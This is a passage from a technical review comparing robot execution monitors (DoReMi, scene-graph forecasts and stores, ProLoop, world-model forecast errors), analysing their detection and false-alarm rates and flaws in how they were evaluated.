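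False alarms from a monitor can make a robot perform worse than it would with no monitor. In a simulated tea-pouring task with ten runs per setting, the robot's controller alone succeeded in 20% of undisturbed runs. It succeeded in none with DoReMi added and in 50% with Code-as-Monitor. The drop from two successes to none could be chance, but the controller with DoReMi also failed every run in all three disturbed settings, where the controller alone succeeded in 10–20%.

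Zhou and colleagues report no false-alarm rate because, they say, it doesn't apply to code that runs continuously. They could still have counted how many healthy runs set off an alarm. In a further test on six tasks, including opening drawers and turning taps, the experimenters discarded any episode that a monitor flagged and started another. This hid all false alarms and let a monitor raise its score by flagging anything doubtful. DoReMi's listed score is exactly 3.3 percentage points below the unmonitored policy's in all six tasks, which is hard to believe if the scores were measured separately.

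Geometric checks also have limits. If a gripper pulls a drawer in the wrong direction and nothing moves, the tracked points may reveal little, and the program can't detect water running from a tap. The points also depend on good camera views. In a task where the robot shelved a book, using one camera instead of two cut success from 65% to 40%. The program still checks only what GPT-4o included, so it could also miss a cup in the coffee machine.

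### Conditions in the planners of 2026

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how well a current checker would do. The idea of a planner that writes its own tests is still in use. In *MotorMind* (2026), the planner writes a criterion with each subgoal for a robot arm, and separate model calls watch the scene and verify the outcome. The calls that watch the scene can't propose actions, so they can't silently replace a motion already under way. The part of the system that chooses the motions receives only the subgoal and its criterion from the planner, so an omission now affects the action as well as the check.

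*PLanAR* (2026) returns to explicit preconditions and effects for each skill, partly because an agent that reasons only in ordinary language can lose track of the scene or fail to notice that it needs a new plan. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026) reports that earlier checkers often give little information about which condition failed when the condition depends on the 3D arrangement of several objects.

*ContextFlow* (2026) changes what happens after the check. Its planner writes a "contract" for each stage of a task, with a goal, the evidence to expect and the kinds of controller that could carry it out. If the evidence doesn't fit, the planner can keep going, ask for more specific evidence, switch to another controller, move on to a later stage, rewrite only the part of the plan that no longer holds, or make a completely new plan. On 30 simulated navigation tasks, ContextFlow reached the goal in 40%,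 compared with 17% for the better of two other systems. Those systems also differed in how they planned and moved, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the contracts.

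## Comparing scene graphs with a forecast or with past successes

A monitor that checks written conditions can miss a cup in the coffee machine because nobody wrote the condition "machine empty". Comparing the whole scene with an expected one removes the need to list conditions. Monitors that do this usually turn both scenes into scene graphs, which represent objects and the relations between them, such as "cup inside machine". Getting the expected graph is harder. A system from 2024 forecasts it with a network trained only on error-free runs, and a system from 2026 looks it up among scenes from earlier successes.

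### A forecast trained on error-free runs

In *Learning to Recover from Plan Execution Errors during Robot Manipulation* (2024), Namasivayam, Tuli and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi describe a monitor for a simulated robot arm that stacks and moves blocks. Its planner is one of a family of smaller systems, not a large language model. These systems, which include the group's earlier *Learning Neuro-symbolic Programs for Language Guided Robot Manipulation* (2022), learn from demonstrations to turn an instruction into a sequence of symbolic actions. The monitor needs only the starting scene and the list of actions, so it could presumably check a language model's plan too, if the plan used the same fixed set of actions.

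Each object in the scene becomes a list of numbers that encodes its appearance and its position in a depth image. The first network takes an action, such as "move A on top of B", together with the numbers for A and B, and predicts the new numbers for A. The numbers for every other object stay the same, much as unaffected facts do in STRIPS. Applying the network repeatedly gives an expected graph for every point in the plan before the robot moves. Because these graphs are computed from the starting scene rather than the latest observation, a fault the monitor misses after step 2 should still show up as a mismatch after step 3.

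A second network compares the expected and observed versions of each object and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. It also needs no examples of failures. The researchers took pairs of consecutive scenes from successful runs and labeled each object as a match with its earlier version unless the robot had moved it, in which case they labeled it a mismatch. They also labeled any two different objects a mismatch. The training data for both networks came from about 3,000 single actions.

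For a scene with $n$ objects, the mismatch count is

$$D(S_1, S_2) = n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(o_i^{(1)}, o_i^{(2)})$$

where $K$ is the second network's verdict on object $i$ in the two scenes. If the arm knocks three blocks off a tower in a five-block scene, two blocks still match and $D = 3$. The individual verdicts also identify which three blocks are out of place.

To repair a plan, the system searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back to some state in the original plan, then resumes the plan from there. The search uses the same mismatch count, favoring actions that bring $D$ closer to zero, and moves only objects that don't match. In one demonstration, the arm hit a tower during the last of four steps, and the system found a three-step plan to rebuild it. In a test with one to five errors at a single step, the search found a correct repair 99.6% of the time and took 0.06 seconds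 per error. A baseline that used the same count but searched all the way to the goal succeeded 98.8% of the time and took three times as long.

These repair figures cover only errors that the monitor had correctly detected. In the comparison with other planners, the researchers also supplied each action's preconditions and told the system which objects matched from one image to the next. All the tests were in simulation.

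### From 79% precision to 23%

The monitor was correct 94.5% of the time, with 99% recall and 79% precision. Namasivayam and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, but we can calculate one from these three figures if they all describe the same set of checks. The calculation that follows is not in their paper.

Let $\pi$ be the share of checks at which there really is a fault, $a$ the accuracy, $r$ the recall and $p$ the precision. Every wrong verdict is either a missed fault or a false alarm, so

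$$(1-r)\,\pi + r\,\pi\,\frac{1-p}{p} = 1-a$$

With the reported values, the left side is $0.273\,\pi$ and the right side is 0.055, so $\pi$ is about 20%. For 1,000 checks, that gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault (201 checks) | 199 | 2 |
| Step went well (799 checks) | 53 | 746 |

The false-alarm rate is 53 out of 799, or about 6.6%. A fault rate of 20% also fits the design of the experiments, because in two of the three data sets the plans had five steps and the errors occurred at one of them.

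A robot that failed at one step in five would be of little use, so suppose instead that only 2% of steps go wrong and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. In 1,000 checks, it would detect nearly all of the 20 faults and raise 65 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be about 23%.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a flawless ten-step plan is $1-(1-0.066)^{10}$, or about 50%. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, but a robot that interrupted even a third of its flawless runs would be annoying to work with. Each false alarm would probably make the arm pick up a block that was already in the right place, which is risky when the block is part of a tower.

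The main results don't show the effect of false alarms. In the test with the most errors, 99.7% of runs reached the goal even though an error occurred after every step of the original plan. But with so many errors, there was little opportunity for a false alarm.

Namasivayam and colleagues also measured the parts of the monitor separately. The comparison network was correct 98% of the time, the check of preconditions 94.2%, and the matching of objects between images only 88.2%. If all three parts had to be right for a correct verdict and their errors were independent, the overall accuracy would be about 81%, well below the reported 94.5%. Either many wrong matches don't affect the verdict, or the percentages are of different things. Object matching is still the most likely source of false alarms, since swapping the identities of two stationary blocks makes both seem to have moved.

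### A store of scenes that worked

The forecast takes the starting scene for granted. If a cup is in the coffee machine from the beginning, it is in the expected graph as well, and the monitor finds no mismatch until the robot tries to put the mug in. (A separate check of preconditions might detect the cup.)

The system that Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* uses earlier scenes instead. Before each step of the plan, which they call a subtask, it does the following:

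1. Build a scene graph from a color image and a depth image.
2. Retrieve the stored graphs for the same subtask, including those from other tasks. "Pick up mug" may occur both in making coffee and in washing up.
3. Calculate how similar the current graph is to each of them. If the highest score reaches a threshold, carry out the subtask.
4. If no score does, or if nothing is in the store yet, describe the scene and the goal to a language model and ask whether the subtask can go ahead.
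5. If the answer is yes, add the graph to the store and carry out the subtask.
6. If the answer is no, ask for a new plan that deals with the problem the model has identified, and carry that out.

The store starts empty, so the first scenes all go to the language model, which was GPT-4o in most of the experiments. As the store fills, more scenes have a close match in it, and the system calls the model less often.

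To build the graph, the system finds objects with an object detector. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text, to choose each object's state from a list such as "open" or "empty". It works out relations such as "inside" and "on top of" from the objects' positions in the depth image.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples is the occupied coffee machine. As the robot is about to put a mug in the machine, the comparison shows a cup there that isn't in the stored scenes. The language model's explanation is that the mug may not fit. In the new plan, the robot puts down the mug, moves the cup to the counter, picks up the mug again and places it in the machine.

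The robot could have skipped two of those actions if it had noticed the cup before picking up the mug. Regression from the goal would have put "machine empty" on the list from the start. The review *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) finds that no current system replans when a change in the scene graph invalidates the current plan's preconditions. Yu and colleagues' system is close to a counterexample, but it checks only the subtask that is about to start.

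### The same score for a cup and a sugar bowl

The similarity score is the average of three parts, each of which is 1 for identical graphs:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{node}} + S_{\text{edge}} + S_{\text{struc}}}{3}$$

- $S_{\text{node}}$ adds up how closely each object resembles its counterpart in appearance and state, and divides the total by the number of distinct objects in the two graphs together. An extra or missing object therefore lowers it.
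- $S_{\text{edge}}$ is the number of relations that agree, divided by the number of distinct relations in the two graphs together.
- $S_{\text{struc}}$ is 1 minus the average difference in how many relations each object has, scaled by a constant.

In this invented example, the stored scene for place(mug, machine) contains only a mug near a machine. One new scene adds a cup inside the machine, and another adds a sugar bowl beside it. The last row adds the cup to a busier kitchen, with 20 objects and 30 relations that otherwise match the stored scene. The scaling constant is 2 throughout.

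| Difference from the stored scene | Objects | Relations | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup inside the machine | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Sugar bowl beside the machine | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Cup inside the machine, busy kitchen | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The cup and the sugar bowl get the same score because each adds one object and one relation. With a threshold of 0.85, both scenes go to the language model, which has to determine that only the cup matters. In the busy kitchen, the same cup barely lowers the score, so the robot would continue without querying the language model. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by including in the graph only what is relevant to the subtask, but then the monitor again depends on an earlier decision about what matters.

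*Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (Chen, Aijaz and Deng, 2026) uses a narrower comparison for a simulated factory robot, limited to relations between the robot, the target object and its container. After "pick up parcel", the relation "parcel standing on table" should have become "parcel grasped by robot", and if it hasn't, the system detects a fault. A perception error elsewhere in the scene therefore can't cause an alarm, and the system can still catch a missed fault at the next update, about 150 milliseconds later. Applied strictly, though, the rule would also ignore a cup in the coffee machine, because the cup is neither the target object nor its container.

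### Detection rates without healthy runs

Most of the evidence for the store comes from RoboFail, a set of 100 failed household tasks that Liu and colleagues assembled for *REFLECT*. Yu and colleagues checked how often the similarity score flagged the failure, and then removed parts of the comparison one at a time:

| Version | Failures detected |
|---|---|
| Full comparison | 94.01% |
| Without the subtask label | 84.33% |
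| Without the structure score | 82.67% |
| Without matching objects | 74.67% |
| Without matching relations | 70.33% |

Relations contribute the most, which makes sense for failures such as a pot under an apple or a plate in an occupied microwave. The same figures appeared in an earlier preprint, *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025). That version used a fixed store of four successful demonstrations per task and replanned whenever the similarity score was too low. The language model explained the mismatch but couldn't prevent replanning. So the 94% probably applies to the similarity score with a fixed store, not to the 2026 system, in which the language model can approve a scene despite a low score.

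Neither version of the paper reports a false-alarm rate. Every scenario in the detection test contains a failure, so a monitor that rejected every scene would score 100%. Yu and colleagues averaged the results over thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, but raising the threshold cannot lower the score when every scenario is a failure. The real-robot test also used only failures, 30 in total, recorded with a physical arm. GPT-4o recognized 57% of them from images and 77% from scene graphs. When the prompt also listed the objects in the scene, the figures were 80% and 83%, a difference of one failure.

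The task results give some indirect evidence, because each run also includes subtasks that have nothing wrong with them. They come from RoboFail and from 150 further failure scenarios in 30 simulated kitchens:

| Method | Success on RoboFail | Success in new scenarios | Average time in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning | 0% | 0% | 109 s |
| *REFLECT*, replans after the whole task | 64% | 59% | 195 s |
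| *REFLECT*, replans after a failed subtask | 68% | 67% | 169 s |
| GPT-4o checks an image before each subtask | 47% | 50% | 210 s |
| Scene graphs and a growing store | 72% | 79% | 143 s |

On RoboFail, the store beats the better version of *REFLECT* by four or five scenarios out of 100, which could easily be chance. In the new scenarios, it leads by 18 out of 150, which is probably a real difference. The preprint reports a much larger gap, 70% against 30%, on scenarios designed around failures that can't be undone. In one, the robot is about to put sliced lettuce into a bowl full of wine. A check after the action would come too late to prevent the failure, so it isn't surprising that checking first helps most in these scenarios.

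The shorter times suggest that the system doesn't constantly replan for no reason. But one published example, as printed, looks like a false alarm. A four-legged robot is about to open a drawer, and the language model rejects the scene because the drawer is closed. The stored scene may date from after the drawer opened.

Testing directly for false alarms isn't difficult. In *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics*, Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025) also used scene graphs and a vision-language model to check the scene before and after each skill. They ran each of three tasks ten times on a real robot without introducing any failures, and the system raised no false alarms. Thirty such runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% per run, but a monitor that wrongly interrupts half of all runs would almost certainly have raised at least one false alarm.

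### Forecasts and stored runs on the same tasks

The two systems differ in so many ways that their results don't show whether a forecast or a store of past successes gives better expected scenes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compares the two approaches more closely by testing both on the same object graphs from six real tasks, including setting tables and sorting groceries. The score based on past successes measures how far each object strays from the nearest path it took in a successful run, and adds a penalty if the objects don't move together in the usual way. The forecast score rises with the error of a network that predicts where the objects will go next. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds for both scores using successful runs they had set aside.

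The results below count individual time steps, not whole runs:

| Tasks | Recall, stored runs | Recall, forecast | False alarms, stored runs | False alarms, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks from an earlier benchmark | 80% | 33% | 12% | 6% |
| Table setting, new data | 95% | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Waste sorting on a conveyor belt | 55% | 59% | 10% | 12% |

Stored runs did better than the forecast on most tasks, even in the new table-setting data, where the forecast had 100 demonstrations to learn from. On the conveyor belt, the two were about equal. Rolland and colleagues attribute this to the belt's constant motion, because the objects never start in quite the same arrangement twice, which makes past runs a poor guide, while a forecast can start from what has just happened. A kitchen where things mostly stay put until someone moves them is probably closer to table setting. The two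 scores also use different mathematics, which could explain some of the difference in results. Both track only the centers of objects, so neither would detect an upside-down cup.

### A harmless change

Suppose a sugar bowl stands on the counter where there has never been one before. This causes no problem for the forecast system, because it starts from the actual scene and the bowl is in both graphs. But if someone moves the bowl while the robot is working, $D$ rises by 1, because the training labels treat every object that has changed position as a mismatch. The repair search then looks for a way to put the bowl back. The formula can't account for a bowl that arrives during the run, since $D$ compares a fixed set of objects.

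When the system compares the scene graph with a store of past successes, a new bowl can lower the similarity score even if nobody touches it. The system then calls the language model, and if the model approves the scene, a similar one will pass next time without a call. A harmless change should therefore usually require only one call. But this depends entirely on the language model's ability to distinguish novelty from failure, which is difficult for every kind of monitor.

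In *RAFAIL*, Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) recorded 178 attempts at three tasks with a real robot arm. For some attempts, they changed the positions of objects or put unrelated ones in the background. Their detector learns what the relation between two objects looks like at each stage of a successful run. It also learns which relations matter at that stage, using labels that a vision-language model produced in advance. It raised a false alarm in 5 of the 43 successful runs (11.6%) and detected 58.5% of the failures.

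When the researchers made the detector treat all relations as important, it detected 85.9% of the failures but raised false alarms in 30 of the 43 successful runs (69.8%). A version that encoded the scene as a whole detected only 40.7% of the failures and raised false alarms in 23 successful runs (53.5%), so it was more likely to raise an alarm in a successful run than in a failed one. These detectors use 3D shapes rather than symbolic graphs, so the rates don't apply to Yu and colleagues' system. But they suggest that comparing whole scenes is a poor way to find failures without a separate way to select the differences that matter.

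### When someone else does the next step

A person who sees the robot stacking blocks might add the next one. The scene would then no longer match the expected state, but the robot would be closer to its goal. PLANEX, the program that monitored the robot Shakey's plans, handled such cases by skipping steps that had become unnecessary.

The basic version of the forecast system tries to return to the state it expected, so if a helper has added a block to the tower, it would take the block off and then put it back. Namasivayam and colleagues therefore added a version that first calculates $D$ between the observed scene and every state in the original plan, and aims for the closest ones. In their example, the robot has finished the first of four steps when a helper does the next two. Two blocks are out of place compared with the expected state after step 1, so $D = 2$. But $D = 0$ for the state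 after step 3, so the robot carries out step 4.

In scenes with six to eight objects, aiming for the single closest state shortened the repair plans by 23% on average. Considering the five closest states shortened them by 36% but took 50% longer to compute. The share of successful repairs also fell from 95.8% to 94.5%, because the search had a time limit.

The store has no equivalent of this, because it contains scenes from before each subtask and doesn't record which step of the current plan a scene corresponds to. Suppose a helper has already put the mug in the coffee machine. The stored scenes for pick(mug) show it on the counter, so the mismatch goes to the language model. The model is given the goal and may well drop the unnecessary steps. But it could also approve the scene because the mug is visible and within reach, and the robot would then take the mug out of the machine. Yu and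 colleagues don't report testing this.

### A bad scene in the store

The last case affects only the store. Suppose the language model overlooks the cup in the coffee machine and approves the scene. The system adds the graph to the store before the robot tries to place the mug. The attempt fails, but nothing in the algorithm removes the graph. Whenever a cup is in the machine again, the current scene matches the stored one almost perfectly, so the robot goes ahead without querying the language model and the monitor misses the same fault.

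Such mistakes are not rare. In the real-robot test, GPT-4o missed 17–23% of the failures when it worked from scene graphs. If it made errors at the same rate when approving scenes, about one in five of the faulty scenes it examined would enter the store. In another published example, Gemini 2.0 Flash, working from an image, approved picking up a pot because the pot was within reach, although a kettle was on the burner where the pot had to go.

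The monitor also becomes more permissive as the store grows. The robot goes ahead if the current scene resembles any stored scene for the subtask, so adding a scene can raise the highest similarity score but never lower it. The system therefore calls the language model less often over time. Some of the avoided calls would have been unnecessary, but others would have found a fault, and the drop in calls doesn't distinguish between them.

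Errors in a description of the current scene tend to get corrected as the robot works. *GraphThink* (2026), a planner that updates its scene graph during execution, relies on failed actions or contradictory observations to reveal wrong entries and trigger replanning. A wrongly approved scene in the store is harder to correct, because it prevents the check that might have exposed the error. Adding a scene only after the subtask had succeeded would keep most of these errors out, but the system would need a reliable way to recognize success, and it currently observes the scene only before each subtask.

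## ProLoop, which separates unfinished steps from failed ones

A step's intended result doesn't hold until the step is finished, so a monitor that checks for it earlier must tell an unfinished step from a failed one. The monitors described so far mostly avoid this problem by checking facts that should already be true, or by waiting until a step begins or ends.

Zou, Liang and colleagues at Zhejiang University presented *ProLoop* in October 2026. The system compares the scene with the intended result after every action. To avoid constant alarms, it distinguishes conditions not yet established from those the evidence contradicts, and treats only a contradiction or a failed command as a sign of trouble.

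### From a subgoal to a verdict

A language model plans one subgoal at a time, such as "heat the mug", which may take several actions. ProLoop then works as follows:

1. A language model turns the subgoal into a short list of desired conditions. Each condition consists of a type of fact, an object and a value, such as "attribute, mug, heated". The other types cover the robot's location, what it can see, what it is holding and how objects relate to each other.
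2. After every action, the system updates a record of the execution state in the same format. Lasting facts stay in the record until new evidence overturns them, while passing ones need a fresh observation. Anything the system can't observe gets the value "unknown".
3. A small trained classifier compares each condition with the record and labels it supported, unresolved or contradicted.
4. A fixed rule combines the labels into one verdict on the subgoal.

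For step 3, a pretrained text encoder converts the condition into a list of numbers $d$ and the whole record into another list $e$. A small neural network receives both lists, their absolute difference $|d-e|$ and their element-by-element product $d \odot e$. It outputs a probability for each of the three labels, and ProLoop selects the most probable one. The researchers trained only this network. Qwen3.8-Max, a large language model, produced the training labels by following written guidelines, and people checked a random sample.

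The rule in step 4 is:

$$\text{progress} = \begin{cases} \text{deviated} & \text{if the last action was invalid or any condition is contradicted} \\ \text{completed} & \text{if the last action was valid and every condition is supported} \\ \text{ongoing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the verdict is "ongoing", the language model that chooses the actions continues without an extra prompt. If it is "deviated", ProLoop adds a description of the conflict to the prompt and asks for a correction. If it is "completed", the system summarizes what later subgoals will need, and the planner writes the next subgoal. A deviation never changes the subgoal, so the method cannot abandon one that has become impossible.

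### Heating a mug

Suppose the language model writes two conditions for "heat the mug": the robot is holding the mug, and the mug is hot. The table shows an invented run in a simplified kitchen, where one command heats whatever the robot is holding.

| What has just happened | "Holding mug" | "Mug is hot" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches the microwave, and the mug's temperature is unknown | supported | unresolved | ongoing |
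| The robot gives the heating command in the wrong place, and the command fails | supported | unresolved | deviated |
| The robot cools the mug in the fridge by mistake | supported | contradicted | deviated |
| The robot heats the mug in the microwave | supported | supported | completed |

A monitor that could only answer "hot" or "not hot" would give the same answer in the first three rows.

Unresolved and contradicted are harder to tell apart when the record already contains a value. If the mug came out of the fridge, the record may describe it as cold when the subgoal begins, which contradicts "mug is hot" before the robot has done anything wrong. During place(mug, machine), the record has the mug in the gripper, which, read strictly, conflicts with "mug inside machine". The label definitions don't settle such cases, so the classifier's verdict depends on how similar examples were labeled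 in the training data. The classifier also sees only the latest record, not the changes that led to it.

Like DoReMi's conditions, ProLoop's can miss a failure if the language model leaves out a relevant condition. If it writes only "robot at machine" for the drive across the kitchen, the subgoal counts as completed even when the robot dropped the mug on the way.

### Results in a text-only household

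The main test used ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built by turning simulated household tasks into text games. The agent reads a sentence listing the objects in front of it and replies with a command. ProLoop attempted 134 tasks in rooms that were not in the training data, with a limit of 30 actions per task. The researchers repeated the whole test three times and averaged the results:

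| | With Qwen3-14B | With GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ProLoop, all tasks | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Best baseline, all tasks | 83.6% | 92.5% |
| ProLoop, 110 harder tasks | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Best baseline, 110 harder tasks | 81.2% | 90.9% |

ProLoop with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, did better than any of the baselines with GPT-5.6. The best of those baselines was AdaPlanner, which revises its plan after feedback. With Qwen3-14B, the best baseline was ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct needed 15 actions per task with that model, while ProLoop needed 10.

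With Qwen3-14B, ProLoop failed about 5 of the 134 tasks per run and ReAct failed 22, a gap too large to be due to chance. With GPT-5.6, ProLoop failed about 3 and ReAct about 10, so chance could explain part of the difference. The three runs gave similar scores, but they all used the same tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on other tasks. On the 24 easier tasks, ProLoop had no advantage over AdaPlanner, which completed all of them with either model.

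Most of the gain seems to come from the classifier. When Zou and colleagues had a language model judge the same conditions and records instead, success with Qwen3-14B fell to 86.6%, only two tasks better than the 85.1% they measured with no progress monitoring. But the comparison favors the classifier, which had learned from a much larger model's labels on the same kind of text. A stronger language model might judge better. The researchers also didn't test the simplest alternative, an ordinary program that looks up each condition in the record. In a text game, where the conditions and records already use the same format, such a program might do nearly as well as the classifier.

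These results show that ProLoop helps an agent keep track of its progress through a long task, but they are much weaker evidence that it detects physical faults. ALFWorld describes its state in text, which ProLoop reads with fixed parsing rules, so perception is nearly error-free. When a command fails, the game returns "Nothing happens", and ProLoop treats the invalid action as a deviation without running the classifier. Valid commands always work in the text version, so the test includes no physical faults such as a dropped mug. The deviations are therefore mostly the agent's own mistakes, and the researchers report no false-alarm or missed-fault rate for them.

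In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tested how well an agent trained on text could work from images. In unseen rooms, it completed 35% of the tasks as text games but only 10% in the visual simulator. With perfect perception and navigation, it completed 26% in the simulator. Object detectors have improved a lot since then, but the result shows that a text-only score can miss many of the failures that occur when an agent works from images.

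The researchers call their 134 tasks "out-of-distribution", by which they mean familiar kinds of task in unfamiliar rooms. The descriptions use the same sentence templates as the training data, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar sensor data, such as images from a dark kitchen.

In a smaller test, a physical two-armed mobile robot was given two tasks, preparing breakfast and tidying a table, ten times each, with a vision-language model reading the camera images. The robot succeeded in 18 of the 20 trials (90%). With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The test included no runs without the monitor, so it's unclear how much ProLoop contributed.

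### Moving on too early or too late

A monitor that recognizes completed steps also decides when the robot moves on to the next one. To measure this, Zou and colleagues compared ProLoop with a version in which the language model declared each subgoal complete on the basis of its own history of actions and observations. People then went through the logs, with help from a language model, to find when each subgoal had really been completed:

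| Change to the next subgoal | ProLoop | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| Late | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| Premature | 0% | 16.1% |
| Never, although the subgoal was complete | 0% | 3.3% |

Moving to the next step too late wastes actions, while moving on too early can leave the rest of the plan without something it needs, as when the robot starts the coffee machine before the mug is inside. A robot can also end the whole task too early because it wrongly judges the task complete. In *ICLWorld* (2026), between 24% and 56% of failed robot runs, depending on the model, ended with a false claim of completion.

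In a text game, though, ending a subgoal too early often does little harm. If each of four subgoals had an independent 16% chance of ending too early, this would happen at least once in about half of all four-subgoal tasks. But the version without the monitor completed 83% of the harder tasks, probably because the agent could go back and finish incomplete subgoals. A robot can't go back and finish placing a mug on a shelf if it lets go before the mug is over the shelf.

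Moving on at the wrong time also leaves the agent working toward the wrong subgoal. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested fast models that choose an action from a list without writing out their reasoning. On ALFWorld, telling one of these models the next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points, while adding a block of facts about the situation raised it by 5 at most. This may explain why better timing helped ProLoop so much even though both versions could read the same text.

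Recognizing a finished step is harder from camera images. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, trained a network to estimate how far a robot has progressed through a step, on a scale of 11 stages. When the network predicts the last stage, the robot moves on. They compared its timing with a simulator's exact record in 500 cases per method:

| Method | Early | On time | False switch at the time limit |
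|---|---|---|---|
| 11 stages, six images | 2.6% | 96.6% | 0.8% |
| 11 stages, current image only | 12.8% | 77.0% | 10.2% |
| Done or not done | 1.2% | 55.4% | 43.4% |

Unlike a single image, a short sequence of images shows which way things are moving. The done-or-not-done classifier rarely moved on early, but it often failed to detect that a step was finished. Replacing the best version with the simulator's exact signal for when a step was finished raised the average number of consecutive steps completed only from 7.35 to 7.37. *GraphPoint* (2026) guards against moving on too early with a simpler rule, which requires estimated progress to exceed 0.9 at two checks in a row.

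Neither of these progress estimates has a category for failure, so a robot that has dropped its mug may appear to be making slow progress. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses all three categories on a simulated humanoid robot. About once a second, a vision-language model compares images and contact data with those from the start of the skill and answers "in progress", "success" or "failure". The monitor caught 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 8%. Three of the four false alarms came from approaches in which the robot's hands appeared to touch a box but didn't. Both missed failures were failed grasps that the model still labeled "in progress" after the skill had ended. A monitor that can only answer "success" or "failure" can't make this mistake.

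### When a fact stays unresolved

A camera can't see whether a mug is hot. If nothing else reports the temperature, "mug is hot" stays unresolved after the microwave has finished, and ProLoop's verdict stays "ongoing". Because the rule has no time limit, the robot never moves on and the monitor never raises an alarm. The ALFWorld test avoids this problem because the game reports that the mug has been heated, and the limit of 30 actions would end the run in any case.

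This problem also has a name in runtime verification, the study of how to check a running system against a formal specification. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a sequence of observations "ugly" if no later observations can lead to a definite verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) describes how to work out in advance whether a definite verdict is possible within a given number of steps. By applying such an analysis to the mug, the designer would learn before running the robot that a camera alone isn't enough.

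A robot can avoid getting stuck if its monitor assumes that unseen facts are as expected. *DKPROMPT* (2024) does this for facts its robot can't perceive, such as whether an appliance is on. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) uses a language model to compare predicted and actual states, and likewise instructs it to count missing information as a match. The robot keeps going, but the monitor misses every fault that involves an unseen fact.

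A time limit is a better default, although it can't show whether the mug is hot. A step that has taken far longer than usual has probably gone wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives its vision-language model the elapsed time because a slow robot and a stalled one can look the same on video.

The robot can also check facts it is unsure of. In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), the planner treats each fact as known to be true, known to be false or unknown, and can add actions that gather information, such as looking into a cup to see whether it is empty. These actions take time, and checking everything can bring the robot to a halt.

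In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo on the Moon. One version had to verify every precondition before every action, and it could get stuck. It ran out of planning attempts in 328 of 21,000 trials with error-free sensors. In 319 of those, it didn't know whether it was holding something, or what it was holding. It had to empty its gripper before it could read an item's label, but it couldn't put anything down until it had verified that a surface was free, which also required an empty gripper.

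Their solution lets the rover take a reversible action based on a guess, but only once for each fact. If the attempt doesn't work, the rover must check that fact before relying on it again. Before an irreversible action, such as handing over cargo that then locks in place, it must verify every precondition. This version never got stuck in those 21,000 trials and never took an irreversible action on a false assumption, while a version that guessed before every action took one in about 7% of the trials. In the coffee task, the robot could drive to the machine without being sure that it was empty, but it would have to confirm that the mug was inside before pressing start, because it couldn't undo a spill.

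In more detailed simulations with a language-model planner, 22.4% of the judgments about whether an item was in place were still inconclusive, mostly because the destination was outside the camera's view. In one run, the rover had finished its task but could not get the evidence to confirm it, and the planner eventually gave up.

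## Comparing sensor data with a world model's forecast

Most of the monitors described so far turn sensor data into statements such as "mug in gripper" before comparing anything. A monitor built on a world model can skip that step. The world model takes recent camera images, and usually the robot's next actions, and predicts what the camera will record over the next second or so. The monitor then compares this forecast with the images that arrive. Because nobody has to list conditions or name relations, the monitor can in principle detect faults that the planner's vocabulary doesn't cover. But the comparison produces a single number, which doesn't identify the fault.

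*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by what its predictions are used for, and those predictions can be of pixels, object positions or learned features. Features are lists of numbers in which a neural network summarizes an image. Most of the monitors below predict features rather than pixels, because many pixel changes, such as a moving shadow, have nothing to do with the task.

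### The average gap

The simplest measure is the average difference between predicted and measured values over a short horizon. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use it to decide when a robot should retrain itself. For a measured quantity $x$, with forecasts $\hat{x}$ for the next $n$ steps,

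$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|$$

Suppose the forecast puts a mug at a height of 90 cm for the next three steps, and the measured heights are 90, 80 and 60 cm. The gaps are 0, 10 and 30 cm, so their mean, $e_t$, is about 13 cm. Domberg and Schildbach use 15 steps, average the error over all measured quantities, and raise an alarm when this average is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. If the mug's error had a recent mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, an error above 2.5 cm would raise the alarm.

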